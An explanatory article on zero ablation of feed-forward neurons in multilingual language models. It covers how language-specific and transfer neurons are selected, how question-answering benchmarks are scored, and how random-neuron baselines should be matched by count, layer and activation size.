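# Testing whether multilingual question answering depends on chosen neurons: zero ablation and random-neuron baselines

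## Neurons, multilingual models and question-answering tests

Zero ablation tests whether a neural network relies on particular internal units. A researcher sets the output of those units to zero while the network runs, without retraining it, and measures how much worse it performs. Several research groups have applied the method to multilingual language models. They choose a small set of neurons that seems to matter for handling a language, switch it off, and ask the model questions in languages such as Japanese, German and Thai. Because damage to any part of a model might hurt its performance, they also switch off randomly chosen neurons and compare the two drops in performance. Judging this comparison requires knowing what a neuron is in these models, why researchers expected a few neurons to matter so much for multilingual tasks, and how answers are scored.

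### What a neuron is

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

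The feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector **x** by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote this as a sum (leaving out constant terms):

$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

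Here **k**ᵢ is one row of the first matrix and **v**ᵢ is the matching row of the second. The dot product **x**·**k**ᵢ measures how well the token's vector fits the pattern **k**ᵢ, and f turns it into a single number, the activation, which multiplies **v**ᵢ. This value vector is the same for every text. From here on, "neuron" means one term of this sum, a unit of a feed-forward layer whose activation scales its value vector.

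Geva and colleagues also studied what the terms do, in a 16-layer English model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons and gave annotators the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as text ending in a range of times. A typical input produced non-zero activations in 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top-ranked word in the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked word for any single neuron in it. The output therefore combines hundreds of contributions, and it would be a little surprising if removing a few arbitrary ones had much effect.

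Most current models use a gated version of the layer, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced to transformers. It has three matrices instead of two, and the activation becomes a product of two numbers:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)\times(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

The first factor is the gate. If **x**·**g**ᵢ is 2 and **x**·**u**ᵢ is −1.5, the gate is about 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64. This variant is called SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Google's Gemma uses a close relative with a different gate function, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). The layer's output is still a sum of value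 vectors, each multiplied by its activation. Recent interpretability work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the ungated form of the same formula.

The gate changes what a zero activation means. In the older model that Geva and colleagues studied, f turned every negative number into zero, so a neuron at zero was inactive. In a gated layer the activation can be positive or negative, and a neuron at −2.64 subtracts as much of its value vector as one at +2.64 adds. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero. This convention suits gated models less well, because it counts neurons with large negative activations as inactive.

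### The residual stream

A layer does not replace the token's vector. It adds to it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, describe each feed-forward output as an additive update, made up of one small update per neuron. With attention included, and ignoring some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

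$$\mathbf{h}^{l} = \mathbf{h}^{l-1} + \mathbf{a}^{l} + \sum_i \alpha_i^{l}\,\mathbf{v}_i^{l}$$

where **h** is the running vector, **a** the output of attention and l the number of the layer. The running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies it by one more matrix to get a probability for every possible next token.

Setting one activation to zero therefore removes αᵢ**v**ᵢ from the stream at that layer and changes nothing else there. Every later layer then computes from a changed vector, and may amplify the change or offset part of it. Researchers therefore can't calculate the effect on the answer from the removed terms alone, and have to run the model to measure it.

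### How many neurons there are

Meta's LLaMA3-8B appears most often in the experiments on transfer neurons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward width of 14,336. It therefore has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. A set of 1,000 is 0.218 percent of them, which agrees with the 0.2 percent that Tezuka and Inoue (2025) report in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* for the sets they switch off.

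The percentage is tiny, but it depends on which neurons are counted. Tezuka and Inoue look for one of their two types of neuron only in layers 1 to 20, which hold 286,720 neurons, so 1,000 neurons are 0.35 percent of that total. If all 1,000 were in a single layer, they would be 7 percent of it. Each neuron also has many parameters. In a gated layer, a neuron has two input vectors and one value vector of 4,096 numbers each, or 12,288 parameters in total. Together, the neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters.

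Studies may also count different things when they report percentages of neurons. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a neuron as a single row or column of any parameter matrix, including those in attention, so their sets of about 0.13 percent are a share of a different total. Within the feed-forward layer, the difference in definition matters little in practice. Zhao and colleagues note that zeroing either column k of the "up" matrix or row k of the "down" matrix, which holds the value vectors, forces the same activation to zero.

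### Three stages

Most of these experiments look for a small set of neurons because of a hypothesis about how models handle languages other than English. According to this hypothesis, early layers turn input in any language into a shared form that is close to English. Middle layers solve the task in that form, and late layers turn the result back into the language of the question.

Zhao and colleagues developed their account of multilingual processing in stages by giving two models non-English questions and converting the vectors at each layer into the nearest vocabulary tokens. These tokens were mostly non-English in the first layers, mostly English in the middle layers and mostly non-English again in the last layers. In their account, attention is used for reasoning in English during the middle stage, while the feed-forward layers supply knowledge from several languages.

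Tezuka and Inoue ran 1,000 questions in each of five languages through LLaMA3-8B, took the vector of the last token at every layer, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The languages formed separate clusters in the first layers, drew together towards the middle and separated again. A two-dimensional plot of 4,096-dimensional vectors can mislead, so they also checked whether an English sentence and its translation had the same nearest neighbours, each within its own language. That agreement also peaked in the middle layers.

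Dutch and Italian stayed near English in every layer, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it, so languages share the space to different degrees. How English-centred the middle layers are probably depends on training. Only about 8 percent of the tokens in Llama 3's training mix were multilingual, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese took the central role in Chinese Llama, a bilingual model. Tezuka and Inoue assume that the shared space is English-centred, but they also cite Zeng and colleagues, who propose a common space without calling it English.

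A larger gap is that this evidence shows where the vectors lie but not that the model needs them there to answer questions. Two clusters could move closer together for reasons unrelated to solving the task. Tezuka and Inoue propose that Type-1 transfer neurons move representations into the shared space and Type-2 neurons move them out. If that is right, switching off the Type-1 neurons should make answers to non-English questions worse, which zero ablation can test.

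### The question sets

MKQA is the main test in Tezuka and Inoue's work. To build it, Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) had translators put 10,000 questions that real users had asked in English into 25 more languages and dialects. The model gets only the question, such as who produces the most pistachios in the world, with no passage to read. Each language has its own list of acceptable answers, and answers are scored by exact match or token F1. About a third of the questions (32.4 percent) have no short answer, so a system that always declines to answer gets 32.4 points out of 100 under the official scoring. Data quality varies somewhat by language. In a small check, graders accepted 97 percent of the answers in English, 91 percent in German and 89 percent in simplified Chinese.

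XQuAD tests reading rather than memory, because the answer to each question is always a span of the accompanying paragraph. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, selected 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from *SQuAD* (2016), an English reading test built on Wikipedia. Professional translators put them into Spanish, German, Greek, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai, Chinese and Hindi. Artetxe and colleagues scored answers by F1 and exact match, while Zhao and colleagues, who use XQuAD to test understanding, report accuracy. Their experiments cover six languages, including French, which is not in XQuAD.

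Zhao and colleagues test knowledge with X-CSQA (2021) in English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, again scoring by accuracy.

Each MzsRE prompt states a made-up fact that contradicts the real one, and the model has to answer according to the prompt. The dataset has 743 items per language. Wang and colleagues use English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese. They state the fact in one language, ask about it in another, and score the answers by accuracy. A high score reflects use of the context more than stored knowledge.

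MMLU-ProX, a multilingual benchmark of broad reasoning ability from 2025, serves Tezuka and Inoue as a second check on their MKQA results.

### Accuracy, exact match and token F1

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Exact match is a strict form of accuracy for free-text answers. A prediction counts as correct only if it is identical to one of the reference answers after the scorer removes punctuation and articles.

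Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the reference as bags of tokens and counts the tokens they have in common. Precision P is that count divided by the length of the prediction, recall R is the count divided by the length of the reference, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*SQuAD* mentions that one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference, it has four tokens once "the" is removed. The short answer has two tokens, and both occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5 and F1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match gives zero. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best F1, and the score for a language is the average over its questions.

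The pistachio question shows that F1 depends on more than knowledge. The English reference answers include "Iran". A model that replies "Iran produces the most pistachios" is right, but only one of the four tokens left after removing "the" matches, so it gets P = 0.25, R = 1 and F1 = 0.4. An ablation that only made a model wordier would therefore lower its F1.

The score also depends on the language of the reply. The Dutch reference is "Iran", spelled as in English, while the Japanese and Korean references are in their own scripts. A model that switches to English therefore still gets full marks on this question in Dutch but scores zero in Japanese or Korean, even though its knowledge is the same. Japanese also puts no spaces between words, so its F1 depends on how the scorer splits the text into tokens. These differences make comparing drops in F1 between languages riskier than comparing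 two ablations within one language.

### The experiment in outline

The basic design requires running the model three times on the same questions in the same language. The first run leaves the model intact. The second sets the activations of the neurons under test to zero. The third does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which Tezuka and Inoue draw from the same layers as the neurons under test.

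Call the three scores S₀, S_T and S_R. The targeted set costs S₀ − S_T and the random one S₀ − S_R, and the gap over random is the difference between these losses:

$$(S_0 - S_T) - (S_0 - S_R) = S_R - S_T$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 0.60 intact, 0.40 without the targeted neurons and 0.58 without the random ones. The losses are 0.20 and 0.02, and the gap between them is 0.18.

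The intact model's score cancels out of the gap, but it limits how large the losses can be. In one of Wang and colleagues' MzsRE tests, the intact model answered 96.2 percent of questions correctly in English and 6.3 percent in Thai. Ablation could therefore have lowered the Thai score by at most 6.3 points, however much the model relied on the ablated neurons.

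## Choosing a set of neurons and setting it to zero

Researchers have to find the targeted neurons before they can do the three runs. They feed the model text in several languages, compute a score for every neuron, and keep the top-ranked ones. Most of the scores in use date from 2024. They measure different things, so they yield different sets of neurons from the same model, and a random baseline that is fair for one set may be unfair for another.

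### Activation probability and entropy

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated the search as a classification problem. They ran 500 texts in each of six languages through models such as BLOOM and Llama 2, and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a text. A neuron scored high for French if its average was reliably higher on French texts than on the others. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest, because reliably low output on a text also helps identify it as French. They counted more than feed-forward units as neurons, which gave about 1.36 million neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model with about 352,000 feed-forward units.

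Several later groups have instead built on language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They gave each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and measured the share of tokens in language k on which neuron i was active:

$$p_i^k = \Pr\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i) > 0 \;\big|\; \text{language } k\big)$$

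"Active" refers only to the gate here. The other factor, **x**·**u**ᵢ, plays no part, so a neuron with a gate of 1.76 and an activation of −2.64 counts as active. The next step is to scale the shares so that they add up to 1 across languages, and take the entropy:

$$q_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_m p_i^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \ln q_i^k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 90 percent of Japanese tokens and on 5 percent of tokens in each of three other languages. The shares add up to 1.05, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.857 for Japanese and 0.048 for each of the others. Japanese contributes 0.132 to the entropy and each other language contributes 0.145, for a total of 0.57. A neuron that is equally active in all four languages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Low entropy therefore means activity is concentrated in one or two languages.

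The scaling discards the overall rate, so a neuron active on 0.9 percent of Japanese tokens and 0.05 percent of the others also gets an entropy of 0.57, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, but assigned a neuron to a language only if its activation probability for that language exceeded the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, that threshold was 0.515. A neuron can belong to several languages, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

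### The change in a layer's output

Zhao and colleagues ask how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is missing. They call their method Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND). If T is the layer, **h** its input for document c, and T without i the same layer with neuron i removed, the importance of the neuron is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(i \mid c) = \big\lVert\, T_{\setminus i}(\mathbf{h}) - T(\mathbf{h}) \,\big\rVert_2$$

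A neuron is specific to a language if its importance reaches a threshold ε for every document in a collection of web text in that language.

Removing neurons one at a time would take very long, but the feed-forward layer allows a shortcut, since removing neuron i changes the layer's output by exactly αᵢ**v**ᵢ. For a single token the importance is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(i \mid c) = |\alpha_i|\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_i\rVert$$

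and one run of the model gives this for every neuron at once. (For the query and key matrices in attention, the parallel version is only an approximation.) Wang and colleagues divide the same product by its sum over the layer and use the result as a "contribution score".

The PLND condition considers only one language at a time, so a neuron with a long value vector and large activations on all text would pass it for every language. LAPE would exclude that neuron. Zhao and colleagues report limited overlap between the English set and the others, and they use further experiments to argue that the overlapping neurons are not general-purpose.

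In a summarization test, zeroing the neurons PLND detected in Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, reduced the average score over four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while zeroing an equal number of random neurons left it at 26.7. Some difference was to be expected, because PLND selects neurons that make large contributions to the layer's output, and most random neurons make small ones. A later method, CRANE, ranks neurons by relevance instead.

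### Movement towards a centroid

To find transfer neurons, Tezuka and Inoue measure the direction in which each neuron pushes the residual stream. They take the vector of a sentence's last token just before the feed-forward layer, **m**, and a target point **C**, and calculate whether adding the neuron's contribution brings **m** closer to **C**:

$$\mathrm{Score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(\mathbf{m}_s + \alpha_{i,s}\mathbf{v}_i,\ \mathbf{C}) - \cos(\mathbf{m}_s,\ \mathbf{C})\Big]$$

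The sum runs over n sentences in the language under study. The paper calls the comparison function "dist", but it is cosine similarity, so a higher value means the vectors are closer. A positive score means that the neuron, acting alone, moves the sentences towards the target on average.

For Type-2 neurons, which should move representations out of the shared space, **C** is the average vector of sentences in that language. For Type-1 neurons, it is the average over pairs of English sentences and their translations, which is the midpoint between the two languages' averages. Tezuka and Inoue compute a separate target for each layer because the English average does not move in a straight line from layer to layer. They search for Type-1 neurons in layers 1 to 20 and Type-2 neurons in layers 21 to 32, and keep the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type.

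The score depends on the direction and size of a neuron's contribution, and on the length of the vector it is added to. If **m** is (1, 0) and the target has direction (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.707. A neuron that adds (0, 0.1) to **m** raises the similarity to 0.774, so its score is 0.067. If **m** is (10, 0), the same contribution raises the similarity by only 0.007. Other things being equal, the method therefore favors neurons that add long vectors in layers where the residual stream is still short. It does not require a neuron to respond to one language more than another.

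### Sorting by the number of languages

Wang and colleagues sort every neuron into one of four types. They give the model the same question in P languages, look at the last token of the prompt, and count the languages in which the neuron's activation is above zero:

$$n_i = \sum_{k=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}\big[\alpha_i^k > 0\big]$$

The neuron is all-shared if n is P, specific if n is 1 and non-activated if n is 0. Everything in between is partial-shared.

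Neurons are labeled separately for each question. Almost no neuron kept the same label across all the questions in a test set, and fewer than 10 percent of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive throughout. The set of neurons to zero therefore appears to change with every question, whereas LAPE, PLND and the transfer-neuron score each produce a fixed list.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, returned to fixed lists. They subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from its LAPE score and keep the lowest 1 percent:

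$$\mathrm{score}_i = \mathrm{LAPE}_i - \lambda \max_k p_i^k$$

The extra term selects neurons that are very active in several languages, which entropy alone would reject. The next step is to count the languages in which each neuron's activation probability exceeds a threshold. A neuron is language-specific if the count is one, general if it includes all the languages, and "language-related" if it falls in between.

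This method found far fewer neurons for English than for other languages. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, English had 46 specific and 603 related neurons, while the other nine languages averaged 613 and 2,006. Tang and colleagues had already found the same imbalance in the largest LLaMA-2, with 836 neurons for English and roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the English neurons are classified as general because nearly every language uses them.

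### Comparing whole distributions

A method from September 2026 suggests another explanation. LAPE and its successors record only whether the gate is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the gate's full range of values, including negative ones. For each neuron and language it estimates the distribution of gate values from 100,000 tokens, and then calculates how much the distributions for two languages overlap:

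$$S_i[k,m] = \int \min\big(f_i^k(v),\, f_i^m(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here f is the probability density of the gate value v. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The next step divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, about 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron goes into the set and is assigned to the language or languages in the smaller group.

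If a neuron's gate is always positive, with values near 3 on French text and near 1 on all other text, its activation probability is 100 percent in every language, so LAPE gives it the highest possible entropy. But the new method selects this neuron, because the distribution of its values on French text barely overlaps with the distributions for other languages.

Across seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, the method found 2,972 neurons tied to a single language, while LAPE found 4,587. The test replaced each neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages and measured how much this lowered the probability the model assigned to real text in the target language. On Wikipedia text not used to select the neurons, the average drop per neuron was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy in the target language fell by 4.94 points from an average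 of 47.0, compared with a fall of 2.75 points for LAPE. On MGSM, a set of school math problems, it fell by 9.44 points, compared with 6.96 for LAPE. Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed.

The English set had 188 neurons, and 70 percent of them had a negative average gate value on English text. LAPE found only 61 English neurons, and replacing their values had almost no effect. Earlier work therefore found few English neurons at least partly because it counted only positive values as activity. The method does worse on Chinese, where it finds only 27 single-language neurons. Most of the neurons it links to Chinese are shared with Japanese.

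Shifting the selected neurons produced a loss of 1.198, while shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations produced a loss of 0.013. This control ruled out the possibility that the damage was large only because the shifts were large, which was a concern because this intervention moves each neuron by the separation used to select it.

The activation itself is the gate multiplied by the second factor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive about 25 percent of the time, with the rate differing between languages, but the product is positive about 50 percent of the time in every language, so its sign is almost no help in telling languages apart. Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate lowered the ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the new method.

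### Zeroing step by step

After a feed-forward layer computes its activations, the researcher's code sets the activations of the chosen neurons to zero before the layer multiplies them by their value vectors. Setting a neuron's gate to zero has the same effect, because the gate is one of the factors multiplied to produce the activation.

A layer with three neurons and a residual stream of two numbers shows what happens. Before the feed-forward step the stream holds (1, 1).

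- Neuron A has activation 2 and value vector (1, 0), so it adds (2, 0).
- Neuron B has activation −1.5 and value vector (0, 1), so it adds (0, −1.5).
- Neuron C has activation 0.5 and value vector (1, 1), so it adds (0.5, 0.5).

The stream normally leaves the layer as (3.5, 0), but with B zeroed it leaves as (3.5, 1.5). The second number rises because zeroing B removes its contribution of −1.5.

Suppose neuron D in the next layer responds to the pattern (−0.2, 1) and uses the older activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The pattern's dot product with the intact stream is −0.7, so D is inactive, but its dot product with the changed stream is 0.8, which switches D on. The last row of the table shows what happens if B is set to its average value, say −1.2, instead of zero.

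| Run | Activation of B | Stream after the layer | Activation of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1.5 | (3.5, 0) | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (3.5, 1.5) | 0.8 |
| Mean ablation | −1.2 | (3.5, 0.3) | 0 |

If D's value vector is (0, −1), D subtracts 0.8 from the second number and undoes more than half of the change, which is a small example of self-repair. With the value vector (0, 1), D would increase the change.

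### Which tokens the zeroing affects

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens together, then writes the answer one token at a time. Experiments usually keep the chosen neurons at zero during both stages. Zeroing them at every prompt token changes the vectors from which attention in later layers computes its stored information about the prompt. Every answer token, including the first, depends on this information. If the first token changes, the model also has to continue from a different token.

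Zeroing neurons only during generation would leave them active while the model processes the prompt. This would be a poor test of Type-1 neurons, which supposedly process the question. Zhao and colleagues define removing a neuron as setting its parameters to zero, which affects every position, including those in the prompt.

Studies often select neurons using fewer tokens than zeroing affects. Tezuka and Inoue score neurons on the last token of a sentence, and Wang and colleagues classify them on the last token of the prompt. A neuron may behave quite differently on earlier tokens. Fewer than 0.8 percent of the neurons that Wang and colleagues label non-activated are inactive at every token of the prompt.

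### Why zero need not mean "off"

In models with smoother activation functions or gates, a neuron may never be exactly at zero, and its usual value may not be close to zero. Neuron B in the example is usually at −1.2, so setting it to zero puts it in an unusual state.

Wang and colleagues zeroed the non-activated neurons of BLOOMZ-7B, those with activations at or below zero on the last token. These made up about three-quarters of the total. English accuracy fell from 53.8 to 36.6 percent on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 96.2 to 36.1 percent on MzsRE. If those neurons had really been off, zeroing them would have changed nothing. The likely reasons for the drop are that many small negative activations can add up to a large contribution and that the same neurons may be active on earlier tokens.

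Zeroing a neuron can also do almost nothing, because zero may be very close to the neuron's normal value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested both zeroing and substituting the average from other languages on its 188 English neurons. Zeroing raised the loss on English text by 0.011, so a researcher who only zeroed the neurons would have concluded that they did not matter. Substitution raised the loss by 1.466. On English text, these neurons' average gate values lie about half a standard deviation from zero, while the substitutes lie about 1.6 standard deviations from the English average.

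This explanation works less well for Spanish, where the substitute values average close to zero (−0.01) yet substitution did eleven times as much damage as zeroing (1.843 against 0.165). Some individual neurons may have substitute values well away from zero that cancel out in the average. The choice of intervention also affects the comparison between detection methods. Repeating the per-neuron calculation with the zero-ablation results for the same model reduces the new method's advantage over LAPE from 4.9 times to about 2.4 times.

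Some experiments set neurons to a fixed value other than zero. To make the model write in a target language, Kojima and colleagues set their neurons to the median output for that language. Other experiments use a percentile of a neuron's activations.

### Zero ablation against mean ablation

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compare the two kinds of ablation across seven models, with random controls for both. They looked for units that respond to grammatical errors, where a unit is a single number in the residual stream after each layer, not a feed-forward neuron. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, they selected the 1 percent of units whose values differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then ablated those units and tested whether the model still assigned a higher probability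 to the correct sentence in a pair.

| Ablation | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units | Gap over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 points |
| Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 2.06 points |

The losses from the selected units are almost identical, but the gap over random is nearly three times as large with zero ablation. This difference would not be visible without the random controls.

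For five of the models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated almost perfectly across phenomena, at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT2-XL. For mean ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set every ablated unit to a single average, calculated over all units in all layers from the last tokens of correct sentences, instead of giving each unit its own average. In the five models with high correlations, this average was within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two ablations were practically the same. The extra damage from random units under mean ablation therefore probably comes mostly from GPT2-XL and Gemma.

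The study shows that the replacement value can change the random baseline much more than it changes the loss from the targeted set. So the high correlations do not show that zeroing a neuron is generally equivalent to setting it to its own average, and the English result above is a counterexample for feed-forward neurons.

### Separate data for selection and testing

Ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons on a limited number of sentences will put some near the top by luck, because their scores reflect the names, topics or phrasing of those particular sentences. If the same questions are then used for testing, zeroing these neurons may well lower accuracy, because they mattered for those questions. Random neurons were not selected using the test questions, so the measured difference between zeroing chosen neurons and zeroing random ones will be too large.

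Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units on 500 sentence pairs and tested them on another 500. The sets they found in two separate halves of the data shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Tezuka and Inoue selected transfer neurons on 1,000 sentences and used 1,000 others to measure how zeroing those neurons affected the similarity between languages. Zhang and colleagues used MGSM for both, selecting neurons on answers to its questions, but they also checked how far the selection depended on the dataset. A second selection on different mathematics questions agreed with the first for 92.3 percent of the language-related neurons and 80.7 percent of the language-specific ones, so about a fifth of the language-specific set depended on the questions.

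Test data can leak in less obvious ways. Zhao and colleagues detected neurons using general web text, but used the Chinese part of XQuAD, one of their test sets, to decide how many layers belonged to each stage of processing. When a neuron's label depends on the individual question, as in Wang and colleagues' work, each test question affects which neurons are set to zero when the model answers it.

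Even with separate data, a neuron that responds to Japanese place names may look like a neuron for Japanese, because Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different subjects. Wang and colleagues, and Tezuka and Inoue, use translations of the same sentences, which keep the subject constant.

### What each method builds into the set

Even a set chosen on separate data is not a typical sample of the model's neurons.

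| Method | Activity of the chosen neurons | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Gate positive on a large share of tokens in at least one language | Mostly the first and last layers |
| PLND | Large activations, long value vectors or both, in every document | In Mistral, spread fairly evenly over the feed-forward layers, with fewer attention neurons in the middle |
| Transfer-neuron score | Long contributions in the direction of the target | Type-1: layers 1 to 20, especially the first and the middle ones; Type-2: layers 21 to 32, mostly the last |
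| All-shared sorting | Positive at the last token in every language | Depends on the question |
| Distribution overlap | Distinct values for some languages, possibly negative | No restriction on layers |

A set of neurons chosen by LAPE can differ greatly from a random set in both layer and activity. Tang and colleagues found roughly 23,000 such neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, an average of about 290 for each of its 80 layers. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Each neuron also had a positive gate on more than half of the tokens in some language, whereas the average rate in Llama-3.1-8B is about a quarter. Random neurons from the whole model would mostly lie in other layers and be less active. If zeroing the LAPE set did more damage than zeroing a random set, the reason could therefore be the neurons' layers, their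 activity or their connection with a language.

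## What a random-neuron baseline controls for, and how to match it

Removing any large enough set of neurons disturbs the residual stream and may make the model's answers worse, even if those neurons had nothing to do with the language or the task. Generic damage is the part of a performance drop caused by this disturbance, regardless of the neurons' suspected role.

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues used mean ablation, random units did nearly three-quarters as much damage as the selected ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero and mean ablation can both push activations outside the range the model normally produces, so it is hard to tell whether the damage reflects a neuron's importance or a side effect of the intervention.

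Suppose zeroing 1,000 Type-1 neurons lowers token F1 on Japanese questions by 0.2. The drop is equally consistent with three explanations: these neurons move Japanese questions into a shared space, they have unusually large activations, or they lie in a layer where any disturbance does harm. Subtracting a random baseline removes only the explanations that also apply to the random neurons, so the value of the comparison depends on how the researcher samples those neurons.

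### What the damage depends on

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, derive the effect of a single column of weights on a model's output. For neuron i in layer l, their formula implies that zeroing the neuron changes the model's scores for the next token by about

$$\Delta \approx -\,\alpha_i\, W_U\, J_l\, \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. J_l is a matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in the output of layer l changes that final vector.

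The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and zeroing a thousand neurons at once is a large change. It still shows which properties a control set can share with the targeted set: the activations, the lengths of the value vectors, and the layers, which largely determine J_l. If all of these match, the two sets differ mainly in the directions of their value vectors and the texts on which their neurons are active, which are usually the differences the hypothesis is about.

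Cui and colleagues checked the formula by making small changes in 720 cases across nine models. About 98 percent of the time, it correctly predicted whether a token's score would rise or fall. It was worse at predicting which tokens would change most. Its list of the most affected tokens overlapped with the actual list by 21 percent in the earliest layers sampled and by 67 percent in the latest. An early neuron's effect passes through much more computation before reaching the output than a late neuron's does, which is a good reason not to use late neurons as controls for early ones.

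### Equal numbers, drawn uniformly

At a minimum, the control set needs the same number of neurons as the targeted set. This rules out the explanation that removing any set of that size would do the same harm. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses "matched" in this sense, and draws its control neurons uniformly from the whole model.

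Neurons drawn uniformly at random are a weak control because many neurons contribute very little on any given text. In the older model that Geva and colleagues studied, at least half of a layer's activations were exactly zero on a typical input, so zeroing those neurons would have changed nothing. In gated models, few activations are exactly zero, but many may be small.

Zeroing a uniformly drawn random set of neurons can remove much less from the residual stream than zeroing the same number of targeted neurons. Suppose 1 percent of neurons each add a vector of length 2 to the stream, and the rest each add a vector of length 0.05. A detection method that favors large contributions picks 1,000 neurons from the first group, and their vector lengths total 2,000. A uniform draw of 1,000 contains about ten of these neurons and 990 small ones, so the lengths total about 70. The vectors point in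 different directions, so their lengths don't simply add up in the stream, but the targeted ablation still removes far more. If ablating the random set does no damage, the main reason may be that it removed so little.

### Layer and module

Uniform draws also don't match the chosen neurons' distribution across layers. Neurons chosen by LAPE are concentrated in the first and last layers. If those layers are more fragile, ablating the LAPE set will do more harm than ablating a uniform set for that reason alone.

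An experiment on whole layers shows how much position can matter. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has six standard attention layers and 18 layers using a variant that needs less computation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the six standard attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing random sets of six layers raised it to an average of 41,154 across five sets, which makes the attention layers seem less important than random ones. But one of the five sets included the model's first layer and reached 204,370, while the other four averaged only about 350. The first layer is not a standard attention layer, so a control matched on position would have excluded it, and the attention layers would probably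 have seemed more important than the random ones.

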